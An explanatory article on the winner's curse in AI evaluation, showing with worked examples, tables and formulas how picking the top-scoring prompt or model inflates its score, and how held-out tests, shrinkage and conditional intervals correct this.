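# Choosing the best of many AI-generated candidates, and why the winner's score is too high

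## What happens to a score when the best of many is chosen

The *winner's curse* is the tendency of the highest of several uncertain scores to be too high. It arises in AI when a developer or an automated program produces many versions of something, scores each on test questions and keeps the one with the highest score. The versions may be answers, pieces of code, whole models or prompts (written instructions for a language model). Each score depends partly on how good the version is and partly on which questions happened to be in the test. Picking the top score therefore favours versions that were lucky as well as those that are good, and the luck does not carry over to new questions.

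Suppose a developer wants a language model to sort customer messages into categories and has 100 candidate prompts. (A *candidate* is anything that someone generates, scores and may keep.) Suppose also that with any of these prompts, the model sorts 70% of messages correctly in the long run. This figure is a candidate's *true performance*, its expected score on new items from the same source. The developer can only estimate it by testing each prompt on a finite sample, say 200 messages with known labels. A prompt gets 140 of them right on average, but it might get 134 right on one sample and 147 on another. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is about 3.2 percentage points. Most of the 100 scores land between 64% and 76%, and the best one is about 78% on average if each prompt's luck is independent of the others'.

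The 200 messages are the *selection set*, because the developer uses the candidates' scores on them to decide which one to keep. Practitioners often call it a validation or development set. The winning prompt's expected accuracy on new messages is 70%, because its true accuracy was 70% all along. To estimate this before deployment, the developer needs a *held-out set*, meaning items that played no part in producing or choosing the candidate. One retest on 200 held-out messages could still give 67% or 74%, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The *inflation* of the winner's score is its score on the selection set minus its true performance, which is about eight points here.

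The lowest-ranked prompt, which scored about 62%, is also a 70% prompt, so it would gain eight points on average in a retest. The same thing happens on leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models by test score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that among models of equal ability, scores near the top tend to be inflated and scores near the bottom deflated.

The bias in the example comes from picking the highest score. If the developer had picked one prompt at random and then scored it, the score would have been right on average. Van Hasselt (2013) proves in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that if every candidate's score is right on average, the highest score is on average at least as high as the best candidate's true performance. It is strictly higher on average whenever a truly best candidate has any chance of not scoring highest. Real prompts tested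 on the same 200 messages share some of their luck, because a batch of easy messages raises all their scores, so the inflation is smaller than in the example.

### Inflation, improvement and regret

A developer looking at a winning score may want to know how inflated it is, whether the winner is really better than the candidates it beat, or how much performance was lost by not choosing the best candidate in the pool. People often treat these as one question, but their answers can be very different. The loss is called *regret*, and it equals the true performance of the best available candidate minus that of the candidate chosen.

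With 100 equally accurate prompts, the winner's score is eight points too high, but regret is zero because there was no better prompt to choose. More realistically, suppose the prompts' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, about as much as scores vary through sampling luck. The averages then change as follows.

| | All prompts equal | Prompts differ |
|---|---|---|
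| Winner's score on the selection set | 78.1% | 81.5% |
| Winner's true performance | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| True performance of the best prompt in the pool | 70.0% | 78.1% |
| Inflation | 8.1 points | 5.8 points |
| Real gain over an average prompt | 0 | 5.7 points |
| Regret | 0 | 2.4 points |

In the right-hand column, the developer reports a score almost six points too high but has still gained almost six points by choosing among the candidates. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point that such decisions need not be bad, but a naive estimate of their value is too optimistic because the options were selected for looking good.

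*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) relates these quantities for A/B tests, experiments in which a company shows different versions of something to randomly chosen users. Besides inflation and regret, it defines a third gap, between the winner's score and the true performance of the best candidate. Regret equals inflation minus this gap. In the right-hand column, inflation is 5.8 points and the gap is 3.4, so regret is 2.4.

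Regret depends only on which candidate the developer picks. Lowering all 100 scores by six points would make the reported score more accurate without changing the choice. Berman and colleagues used simulations to compare several corrections with the plain rule of picking the top scorer and accepting its score unchanged. They recommend the plain rule for keeping regret low whenever the options really differ, but their recommendation for removing inflation depends on how large the differences are.

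Even a pool of useless candidates has a winner, so the winner's gain is evidence of improvement only if it exceeds what luck alone would produce. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) makes this comparison for prompts that ask a model whether an online comment is toxic. The study compared a starting prompt with 36 alternatives, most of them written by automatic prompt optimizers. It grouped comments by the identity they mention and measured accuracy on the group the model handled worst. On the CivilComments data set, the best of the 36 beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points. If none of the 36 had been any better than the starting prompt, the highest scorer would still have gained 2.7 points on average by luck, so the 1.9-point gain is no evidence of improvement. On another data set, MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, the best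 prompt's gain did exceed what luck would produce.

The test items in that study were separate from the ones the optimizers had used. The best score was still biased upward, because picking the best of 36 results on a test set uses that set for selection.

A real gain can also be overstated. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran GEPA, a prompt optimizer in which a language model studies failed attempts and rewrites the instruction. GEPA returns the candidate that scores best on a selection set, which had only 16 items in one arm of the study. Hu and Tang then scored the starting and returned versions on 600 held-out items. On a question classification task, the gain was 38.8 points on the selection set and 19.2 on the held-out set. On sorting bank customers' queries, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points, and the held-out gain was too small to distinguish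 from zero. On school math problems, where the model already scored 95%, the returned version gained 6.2 points on the selection set but scored 0.9 points lower than the starting version on the held-out set.

Half of the first prompt's gain was luck, but rejecting it would still have lost 19 points of accuracy. Adopting the third prompt would have made a good system slightly worse. All three prompts showed improvement during selection, so the selection scores alone were not enough to distinguish these two cases with any confidence.

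### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea comes from the oil industry. At one sale of drilling leases, the American company Atlantic Richfield (Arco) won everything it bid on, which strained its budget for a couple of years. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco assigned three employees, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, to prevent a repeat. Their 1971 article, "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations", introduced the term "winner's curse".

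The economist Richard Thaler retells the argument in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). Several companies bid on a tract whose oil is worth the same to each of them. Each company asks its experts for an estimate. The estimates are right on average but vary widely, and the company with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most. It wins the tract and then finds less oil than it expected. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a company should feel "ill" after winning against 50 others.

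The bids did vary widely. Thaler reports that in the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. It is less clear whether the winners lost money. One group of economists found an average loss on 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Another group, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found profits, but calculated that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

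Classroom experiments give cleaner evidence because the experimenter knows what the prize is worth. In 48 auctions that Thaler describes, business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than the jar was worth.

Thaler distinguishes two forms of the curse. In one, the winner pays more than the prize is worth. In the milder form, the prize is worth less than the winner estimated, but the winner may still make a profit. The milder form applies to test scores, because a chosen prompt can be a real improvement and still perform below its score.

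*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) shows that the same arithmetic applies to auctions, choosing a model by its validation score, and choosing the best of several generated answers. If the contestants are equally good, the one with the largest error gets the highest score. Accuracy can even make winning less likely. Among ten bidders for the same prize, one with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

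A single manager who compares several projects and picks the one with the highest estimated value is in the same position as the oil company, even without rival bidders. Harrison and March described the resulting disappointment in 1984, in "Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises". Smith and Winkler (2006), in "The Optimizer's Curse", gave it the name that decision analysts now use and showed that selecting the highest estimate leads to disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased.

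Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration has three options, each with an estimate whose standard error is one unit. If the three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 units on average. The original article reported that this shortfall shrank quickly as the options' true values moved apart, but the simulation contained an error. Their 2007 correction gives new figures. With true values one unit apart, the expected shortfall is still 0.54 units, rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The shortfall does not nearly vanish until the true values are three units apart, when it is 0.07 units.

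Machine learning researchers also came across this bias. Van Hasselt cites a case in which the experimenters knew that a classifier's true error rate was 50%, no better than a coin toss. When they tried many settings and took the best result, the estimated error rate was 41.7%.

### Leaked questions and cheating

Contamination and cheating can also make test scores too high. Contamination happens when test questions leak into the text on which a developer trains a model, which may then reproduce the answers from memory. Cheating is deliberate, as when a program is written to recognise the test cases and print the expected results. Both can raise the score of a single model that nobody compared with anything. The winner's curse can occur without either because it comes from sampling noise, so, as Xu and colleagues note, it persists on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have never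 seen. Doubling the number of test items reduces the luck in every score, but it doesn't help if the questions have leaked.

### Why cheap candidates make it matter more

A language model can write 100 prompts in minutes, whereas an oil lease attracts a limited number of bidders and a manager can study only so many projects. Marchenko and Somov's study covered three data sets and several optimizers, and all its model queries cost $89.82 in total. Test items with trustworthy labels are harder to get, so developers can easily end up with many candidates and few items to judge them on.

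Luck can produce a respectable gain even with few candidates. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates this effect for a run of GEPA that scored nine candidates on 100 questions requiring facts from several documents. If none of the nine had been better than the starting prompt, the best would still have shown a typical gain of 2.6 points, and a gain of more than 4.6 points one time in twenty.

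With thousands of candidates, the search can favour worse ones. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) reports image-recognition experiments that ranked candidates by a quick score after one pass through the training data and later retrained them for twenty passes. In one setting, the quick score was almost unrelated to the later result, and of five ways of producing candidates, brute-force search had the highest average quick score and the lowest average result after retraining. The researchers argue that language models avoided this problem because they proposed only 10 to 270 candidates, but they did not test whether the small pool or better proposals made the difference.

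A large pool does help, because it is more likely to contain a good candidate. In the example with unequal prompts, a developer who tries 10 ends up, on average, with a true accuracy of about 73.5% and a score inflated by about 3.5 points. Trying 100 raises the true accuracy to 75.7% and the inflation to 5.8 points. The extra 90 prompts add a little over two points of real accuracy but raise the reported score by more than four.

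## How large the bias is

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the winner's score is too high on average. The proof assumes that every candidate's score is right on average. If B is the candidate with the highest true performance, the top score is at least B's score on any selection set. The average top score is therefore at least B's average score, which equals B's true performance. The winner's true performance cannot exceed B's, so the expected inflation of its score is zero or more. The expected inflation is above zero if B sometimes loses, because the top score is then higher than B's on some selection sets and lower on none.

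The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which depends on the number of candidates, the standard error of their scores, how much the candidates differ in true quality, and how much of the error in their scores is shared.

### Equally good candidates

If the candidates are equally good and the random errors in their scores are independent and roughly normal (bell-shaped), the inflation equals the standard error of one score times the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of candidates. The maximum has probability density K φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) at x, where φ is the density of a single draw and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. This is because any of the K draws can be the maximum, and the other K − 1 must fall below it.

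The average of this distribution has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by numerical integration. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results for up to 200 draws. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln ln K + 0.942)⁴, which is used for the last row below. The right-hand column applies the expected maximum to prompts that are all 70% accurate and are each tested on 200 items, which makes the standard error 3.24 points.

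| Candidates (K) | Expected maximum | √(2 ln K) | Inflation, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 8.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 10.5 points |

Many texts approximate the expected maximum of K draws by √(2 ln K), which is 62% too high for four draws and 15% too high for 1,000. For a million draws it gives 5.26, while the exact value is 4.86. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend dropping it unless the number of draws is "fantastically large". They suggest instead using the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.56/K. This gives 4.87 for a million draws and 2.28 for 50, where the exact value is 2.25.

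The table also shows that inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Doubling the inflation of a 16-candidate pool would take nearly 3,000 candidates. Inflation is more sensitive to the number of items, because using a quarter as many doubles the standard error. Van Hasselt simulated a case with many candidates and few items, in which 1,000 online ads each had 100 viewers and a true click rate of 50%. The highest observed rate was more than 15 percentage points too high on average, compared with the 16 that the formula predicts.

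de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, trace how this bias builds up over the course of a test. Suppose a developer grades all the candidates on one item at a time and keeps running totals. Grading one more item before naming a winner gives the developer a chance to switch if another candidate pulls ahead. The *selection premium* of that item is the expected rise in the top total, after subtracting what each candidate would score without luck. The premiums of all the items add up to the total bias. A premium is largest when the candidates are tied, and it is zero when the leader is too far ahead for one item to matter.

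When candidates are equally good and noise is normal, the number of extra correct answers the winner gets by luck is proportional to √n after n items, so it reaches half its final value a quarter of the way through the test. After 50 items, the highest-scoring of 16 prompts has about 5.7 more correct answers than its ability predicts, which raises its score by 11.4 percentage points. After 200 items, it has about 11.4 extra correct answers, but they raise its score by only 5.7 points.

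The paper concludes that bias builds up mainly during the first √n items, after which a leader emerges. This is too strong for equally good candidates, because by the paper's formula the first 14 items (about √200) of a 200-item test produce only about a quarter of the bias. The number of lucky answers keeps growing, and the inflation in percentage points falls only because the number of items grows faster.

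### How much of a lead is real

Real candidates differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. Each measured score differs from the average by a real difference plus noise. If the two are independent, the variance of the measured scores is the sum of their variances. *Reliability* is the share of that variance that comes from real differences.

Suppose a developer tests 16 prompts on 200 items, and the prompts' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The real differences have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 10.5, so the reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences, is 4/14.5, or 28%. The measured scores have a standard deviation of √14.5, or 3.8 points. The winner is the highest of 16 draws, so its measured score is on average 1.77 × 3.8 = 6.7 points above the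 mean.

The developer multiplies the winner's 6.7-point lead by the reliability to estimate how much of it is real, which gives 1.9 points. This rule is exact when both the real differences and the noise are normally distributed. Ability and luck both contribute to a candidate's lead, on average in proportion to their variances. The rule applies to the winner too, because the developer chose the winner using only the measured scores. Statisticians call the drop from 6.7 to 1.9 *regression to the mean*. Animal breeders use the same calculation, with heritability in place of reliability, to predict how much of the parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

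| | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Standard deviation of measured scores | 3.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Reliability | 28% | 79% |
| Winner's measured lead over the average | 6.7 points | 4.0 points |
| Real part of that lead | 1.9 points | 3.1 points |

With ten times as many items, the winner has a lower score but is a better candidate, and the inflation falls from nearly five points to less than one. If the candidates were equally good, the inflation would fall by a factor of only about three. It falls faster here because the larger test also reduces the role of luck in deciding who wins. A perfect test would show a lead of 3.5 points, with no inflation.

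Hu and Tang checked the rule on instructions that small language models had rewritten for themselves. After scoring each rewrite on 600 held-out items, they picked the best one using a small part of those items, measured its lead on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits. Across nine combinations of model, task and software, the share of the lead that was real differed from the rule's prediction by 6.4 percentage points on average. With 16 items for selection, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%. The number of items alone is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a lead. A developer also needs to know how much the candidates differ, which a later section uses to correct the winner's score.

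Selection can inflate a score even when there is only one new candidate. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 3 points, the standard error of its measured effect is also 3 points, and the developer keeps the change only if it appears to help. A formula from Hu and Tang gives a 16% chance that the developer keeps it. When that happens, the measured gain averages about 1.6 points, which is 4.6 points above the true effect.

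### Shared luck

These calculations assume that each candidate's luck is independent, but candidates tested on the same items share some of it. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler's original article in which two equally good options each have an estimate that is too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher one is biased upward. If the errors are always identical, the estimates are both too high or both too low, equally often, so choosing between them adds no bias.

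Most cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a shared part, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and an individual part with the rest. The shared part shifts all the scores equally, so it cannot affect which candidate wins, and it averages to zero over many selection sets. Only the individual part inflates the winner's score. Its standard deviation is √(1−ρ) times the full standard error, so for equally good candidates the inflation is also √(1−ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. For 100 equally good prompts, it falls from 8.1 points to 5.7 if ρ is 0.5, and to 2.6 if ρ is 0.9.

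Shared luck also leads to better choices when the candidates differ. In the example with 16 unequal prompts and 200 items, a correlation of 0.5 halves the noise variance that matters for selection. The winner's measured lead falls from 6.7 points to 5.4, but the real part of that lead rises from 1.9 to 2.3. This is a good reason to test all candidates on the same items.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, the rewrites in a batch resembled one another more than they resembled the original instruction, and between 40% and 56% of the error variance in their measured gains was shared. If the candidates were equally good, this shared error would reduce the inflation to between 66% and 77% of its size under independence. It also complicates estimates of reliability. Subtracting the full noise variance from the variance of the candidates' scores underestimates the real variance, because the shared part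 of the noise doesn't contribute to differences between candidates. Hu and Tang made this error in a pilot estimate and corrected it in their later analysis.

Luck shared by all the candidates still affects the winner's reported score. It is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, but on any one selection set this error can be larger than the bias from choosing the winner.

### When candidates differ unevenly

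The winner's score is most inflated when all candidates are equally good, because the luckiest one then always wins. If they differ, a less lucky candidate sometimes wins on ability. De la Pena and colleagues prove that the gap between the top score and the best candidate's true performance is also largest when all candidates are equal.

Small differences between the options' true values, however, barely reduce the inflation. In Smith and Winkler's three-option example, spacing the true values 0.4 standard errors apart lowers the inflation from 0.85 standard errors to 0.78. At a spacing of two standard errors, the inflation is 0.21 standard errors, and the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

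Candidates with no chance of winning don't inflate the winner's score. If 84 of 100 prompts have no chance and the other 16 are equally good, the inflation is the same as in a pool of just those 16. An estimate based on the total number of candidates can therefore be too high.

Very bad candidates can also make the reliability rule misleading. Suppose each of 16 prompts has a 4% chance of being broken, which lowers its accuracy by 10 points, and the working prompts are all equally accurate. The true accuracies again have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the rule still predicts that 28% of the winner's lead is real. But almost all the variation comes from broken prompts, which rarely win. On a 200-item test, the winner leads the average by about 6 points, but only 0.4 points of that lead are real.

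The opposite happens if each prompt has a 4% chance of being 10 points better than the others. The standard deviation is the same, but about half of the winner's lead of nearly 8 points is real, because when there is such a prompt, it usually wins.

Hu and Tang saw something closer to the first pattern. Most rewrites after the first one were harmful, and a few were catastrophic. Where the differences had such heavy tails, the reliability rule overstated how much of the lead was real. When Hu and Tang replaced the normal curve with the distribution of effects they had observed, the average prediction error fell from 6.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

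Noise can also have heavy tails, but van Hasselt cites an upper bound that holds for any distribution. For K equally good candidates with the same standard error, it limits the inflation to √(K−1) standard errors, or almost ten for 100 candidates. With normal noise, the inflation for 100 candidates is 2.5 standard errors. This is the better guide for accuracies averaged over a few hundred items, because their noise is usually close to normal.

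### Luck in the items and luck in the run

Language models often give different answers to the same question because the software picks each word partly at random. A score therefore depends on *item luck*, meaning which questions are in the test, and *run luck*, meaning how the random choices turned out. Rerunning the winner on the same questions gives it new run luck but the same item luck.

Suppose a prompt always gets 60% of all possible items right and 20% wrong. It gets the remaining 20% right half the time, so its accuracy is 70%. On a 200-item test, item luck has a standard deviation of 2.8 points and run luck has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Together they give the usual standard error of 3.2 points, and run luck accounts for 24% of the variance.

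Suppose a developer tests 16 such prompts, each of which does better on different items, and the winner scores 75.7% on average. The winner would average 74.4% in a rerun on the same 200 items and 70% on new items. The rerun removes only the inflation that came from run luck. A developer who sees the score hold up could easily conclude that the improvement is real, although more than four points of inflation remain.

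If the same items are easy for all 16 prompts, their item luck is identical and cancels out, so only run luck decides which prompt wins. The winner's score is then inflated by about 2.8 points, and a rerun removes all of that on average. Real prompts fall between these two cases. Averaging several runs per candidate before choosing reduces run luck, but reducing item luck requires more items or different ones.

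In Hu and Tang's self-rewriting experiments, a candidate's score would have changed little if the test were repeated, because the model answering the questions always chose the most probable next word. They expect a larger winner's curse on tasks where repeated attempts can give different results, to the extent that this extra noise differs between candidates. Such variation is common with AI agents and code, which they did not test.

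### The best of many guessers

The normal approximation fails on small tests and when accuracy is near 100%. Suppose 16 candidates each have a true accuracy of 95% and the developer tests them on 16 items. The approximation gives an expected best score of 104.6%. But at least one candidate will almost always get all 16 items right, so the best score is inflated by 5 points, the maximum possible.

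An exact calculation uses the binomial distribution, which describes the number of correct answers when each item has the same chance of success. Let F(k) be the probability that one candidate gets at most k items right. All K independent candidates get at most k right with probability F(k)^K, so the best of them gets exactly k right with probability F(k)^K − F(k−1)^K. The expected best accuracy is the sum of each k times its probability, divided by the number of items.

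Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, applied this formula to random guessing. Researchers often check that a model beats the accuracy expected from one random guesser, which is 50% on questions with two possible answers. When they report the best of many prompts, a fairer comparison is with the expected accuracy of the best of equally many guessers, which Yauney and Mimno call the *maximum random baseline*. With 100 two-choice questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, reaching that average would take more than 10,000 guessers.

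Their main experiment used six language models with about 7 billion parameters each, compressed to make the tasks harder. For each of 16 multiple-choice tasks, with at most 200 questions apiece, they tried up to 200 choices of worked examples to put in the prompt. They repeated this with one, two and four examples per prompt, which gave 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples. The best prompt beat the standard baseline in 255 of them, but in 56 of those 255, or 22%, it did not beat the maximum random baseline. Three tasks accounted for 35 of the 56, and one of the three asks which film a row of emoji represents.

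These were small models on deliberately hard tasks, and Yauney and Mimno found fewer doubtful successes when they reanalysed published results. In two sets of experiments with only ten prompts per task, 3.3% and 6.0% of the results that beat the standard baseline did not beat the stricter one. In a third set, with 320 prompt formats and 1,000 questions per task, the figure was 9.8%.

A result just above the maximum random baseline is still weak evidence, because the baseline is the best guesser's average score, which the best guesser often exceeds. The chance that the best of K guessers gets at least k questions right is 1 − F(k−1)^K, where F(k−1) is the chance that a single guesser gets fewer than k right. A single guesser gets 60 or more of 100 two-choice questions right about 3% of the time, but the best of ten does so 25% of the time.

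The stricter maximum random baseline can also reject prompts that work. It assumes independent guessers, but prompts for the same model tend to get lucky on the same questions, so luck raises the best score less than the baseline assumes. Yauney and Mimno tested how well each baseline predicts whether the chosen prompt will beat chance on held-out questions. The standard baseline was right 82% of the time and the stricter one 79%. The standard baseline wrongly predicted success many more times, while the stricter one more often rejected prompts that did beat chance.

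## Estimating how good the winner really is

A developer who has picked the best of many prompts usually wants to know how accurate that prompt will be on new messages. The most reliable way to find out is to score it once on a held-out set. Its score there is right on average, and an ordinary confidence interval is valid, even if the developer compared thousands of candidates beforehand. The drawback is that the held-out set needs many items. Other methods use only the scores the developer already has, but they need stronger assumptions or give less precise answers.

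### How many new items a held-out test needs

If a prompt's true accuracy is 70%, testing it on 200 held-out items gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6.4 points either side of the measured score. Narrowing that to 2 points either side takes about 2,000 items.

Often the developer wants to know whether the new prompt beats the one already in use. Suppose the old prompt is 70% accurate and the new one is 72% accurate. The table shows how many items the developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

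| Test | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Different items for each prompt | 8,100 per prompt |
| Same items, with only one prompt right on 20% of them | 3,900 |
| Same items, with only one prompt right on 10% of them | 2,000 |

These numbers come from the formula 7.85 × v / d², where d is the difference in accuracy (0.02) and v is the variance of the difference on a single item. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. When both prompts answer the same items, v is almost exactly the share of items that only one of them gets right, so two similar prompts need a much smaller test. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about four times as many items as a 2-point difference.

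The guarantee covers one candidate, chosen before the test, and not the best of several finalists.

### Splitting the items and swapping the halves

A developer who has no new items can split the existing ones, choose a prompt on one half and score it on the other. The score is again right on average, but the choice is worse because it is based on fewer items. In the earlier example of 16 prompts whose true accuracies vary by 2 points, choosing on 200 items gives a real gain of 1.9 points over the average prompt, while choosing on 100 gives 1.4.

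*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) found a similar loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. Picking the best site using only half of the data lowered the average benefit of the chosen program by more than a quarter.

*Cross-fitting* uses every item for scoring. The developer chooses on the first half and scores on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Repeating this over many random splits makes the estimate depend less on any one split. But the developer may choose different prompts on the two halves, so the average estimates how well choosing on half the items works, not how good any particular prompt is. If the developer deploys the prompt that scores highest on all 200 items in the example, the cross-fitted estimate is about half a point too low on average.

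Van Hasselt proves that cross-validation, the general name for such schemes, underestimates the best candidate's true performance on average whenever a worse candidate has some chance of winning. It is unbiased when all candidates are equally good, which is when the top score is most inflated. Its error is sometimes larger than the uncorrected top score's.

Van Hasselt cites proofs that, for normal noise and many other kinds, no estimator of the largest true mean is unbiased in every case. For example, if one candidate's true accuracy stays at 70% while a second candidate's rises from 65% to 75%, the larger of the two stays at 70% until the second overtakes the first, then rises, so its graph has a sharp corner. An estimator's average value has no such corner, because a small change in true accuracy changes the probability of each possible score only slightly. The two graphs therefore cannot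 match everywhere.

This result concerns the best candidate in the pool. A held-out test of the candidate that the developer actually chose is still unbiased.

### Shrinking the winner's score

Suppose a developer has tested eight prompts on 200 messages each, with these results.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 78 | 74 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 68 | 66 | 65 |

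The standard error of each score is about 3.2 points, and we assume for simplicity that the prompts' errors are independent. *Shrinkage* applies the reliability rule to every score, pulling each one toward the average of all the scores.

The eight scores average 70.5%, with a variance of 18.3. Sampling noise accounts for 10.5 of that variance, which leaves 7.8 for real differences between the prompts and gives a reliability of 7.8/18.3, or 43%. Prompt A scored 7.5 points above the average. An estimated 43% of that lead, or about 3.2 points, is real, so its estimated accuracy is 73.7%.

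Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes* because it estimates the distribution of true accuracies from the data and then uses it as a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian estimate needs no further correction for selection, because it already takes all the scores into account and knowing which candidate won adds no information to them. The method requires no extra items, and it leaves the ranking unchanged when all the candidates have the same standard error.

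Its weakness is the prior, since eight scores give only a rough idea of how much prompts differ. Even if the normal curve is right, the scores are compatible with a reliability from zero to 86%, which would put A's accuracy between 70.5% and 77%. The normal curve can also be wrong. Andrews and colleagues simulated choosing American neighborhoods based on how well poor children who grow up there do as adults. Intervals from a normal shrinkage model contained the true value only 1% of the time in some regions and over 80% in others.

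*Tweedie's formula* does not require a normal prior, although it still assumes normal noise. It estimates a candidate's true performance as

x + σ² × (slope of log p at x),

where x is the candidate's score, σ is its standard error and p is the density of measured scores across all candidates. Near the top of the range, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. The faster the scores thin out, the larger the correction. If p is a normal curve with mean m and variance V, the slope is −(x − m)/V. The formula then becomes m + (1 − σ²/V)(x − m), which is the reliability rule used above.

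In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), the statistician Bradley Efron examines the formula as a remedy for selection bias and traces it to a 1956 report by Robbins. The formula needs only the distribution of measured scores, but a developer must estimate that distribution well in the upper tail, where scores are scarce. Geneticists can do this because they measure the effects of very many genetic variants at once, but eight prompts are far too few. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes how geneticists estimate the distribution by sorting the measured effects into bins of equal width.

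### Intervals that allow for the choice

An ordinary 95% interval for prompt A, 71.6% to 84.4%, is too optimistic because A won. Several methods correct for this without assuming anything about how the prompts' true accuracies vary.

The simplest method is to widen all eight intervals enough that they are likely to all be right at once. The *Bonferroni* method divides the permitted 5% error rate by eight and gives each prompt a 99.4% interval. The chance that any of the eight misses is then at most 5%, so the winner's interval is right at least 95% of the time, whichever prompt wins. This widens A's interval to 69.1–86.9%. The method also works when the prompts' random errors are correlated, but it makes the same allowance for selection whether one prompt is far ahead or all eight are tied.

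*Conditional* intervals use the fact that A could win only by beating B's 74%. Given that A won, its score follows a normal curve with everything below 74% cut off. For any true accuracy μ, the chance that a winning score exceeds 78% is Q((78 − μ)/3.24) / Q((74 − μ)/3.24), where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds z. Setting this chance to one half and solving for μ gives an estimate of 77.4%, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Setting it to 2.5% and 97.5% gives the ends of the interval, 67.3% and 84.3%. The 95% coverage holds for each possible winner separately, so if A won many such tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain its true accuracy.

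The table compares these results with what would happen if B had scored 77.5% instead of 74%.

| Method | Estimate for A, B at 74% | 95% interval | Estimate for A, B at 77.5% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.0 | 71.6–84.4 | 78.0 | 71.6–84.4 |
| Shrinkage | 73.7 | | 74.8 | |
| Bonferroni | 78.0 | 69.1–86.9 | 78.0 | 69.1–86.9 |
| Conditional | 77.4 | 67.3–84.3 | 63.9 | 0–82.3 |
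| Hybrid | 77.4 | 68.0–84.5 | 67.9 | 66.9–82.5 |

When B scores almost as high as A, the conditional estimate for A falls below the score of the worst prompt, and the interval becomes useless. A poor prompt that wins by extraordinary luck typically scores barely above the cutoff, and the method cannot rule out that A is such a prompt. Andrews and colleagues cite a proof that these intervals have infinite length on average.

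Their *hybrid* method first builds a very wide Bonferroni-type interval, with 99.5% confidence, and then applies the conditional calculation assuming that the true value lies inside it. The resulting interval can never be longer than the first one. In exchange, the 95% guarantee holds on average over all possible winners, not for each winner separately.

If the developer needs an accuracy of at least 70%, the ordinary interval suggests that A is good enough, but none of the corrected intervals do.

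Shrinkage and the conditional method give different estimates for A even when B scores 74%. The conditional estimate depends only on the scores of A and the runner-up, whereas shrinkage also uses the scores of the other six prompts. If the eight prompts are variations on one idea, their scores are good evidence about A, and the shrinkage estimate of 73.7% is the better guess. That evidence is weaker if A works in a completely different way from the rest.

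In the neighborhood study, the hybrid method lowered the estimated advantage of the chosen neighborhoods from 12.3 to 10.3 percentile points of adult income. Its intervals were about three times as wide as the ordinary ones, and the conditional intervals were 19 times as wide. Corrections can also show that selection does not explain a disappointing replication. In JOBSTART, one site in San Jose raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but when 12 other sites tried to copy its program, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. The San Jose site was so far ahead of the others that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse cannot explain the failure, and that the program's effect differed at the new sites.

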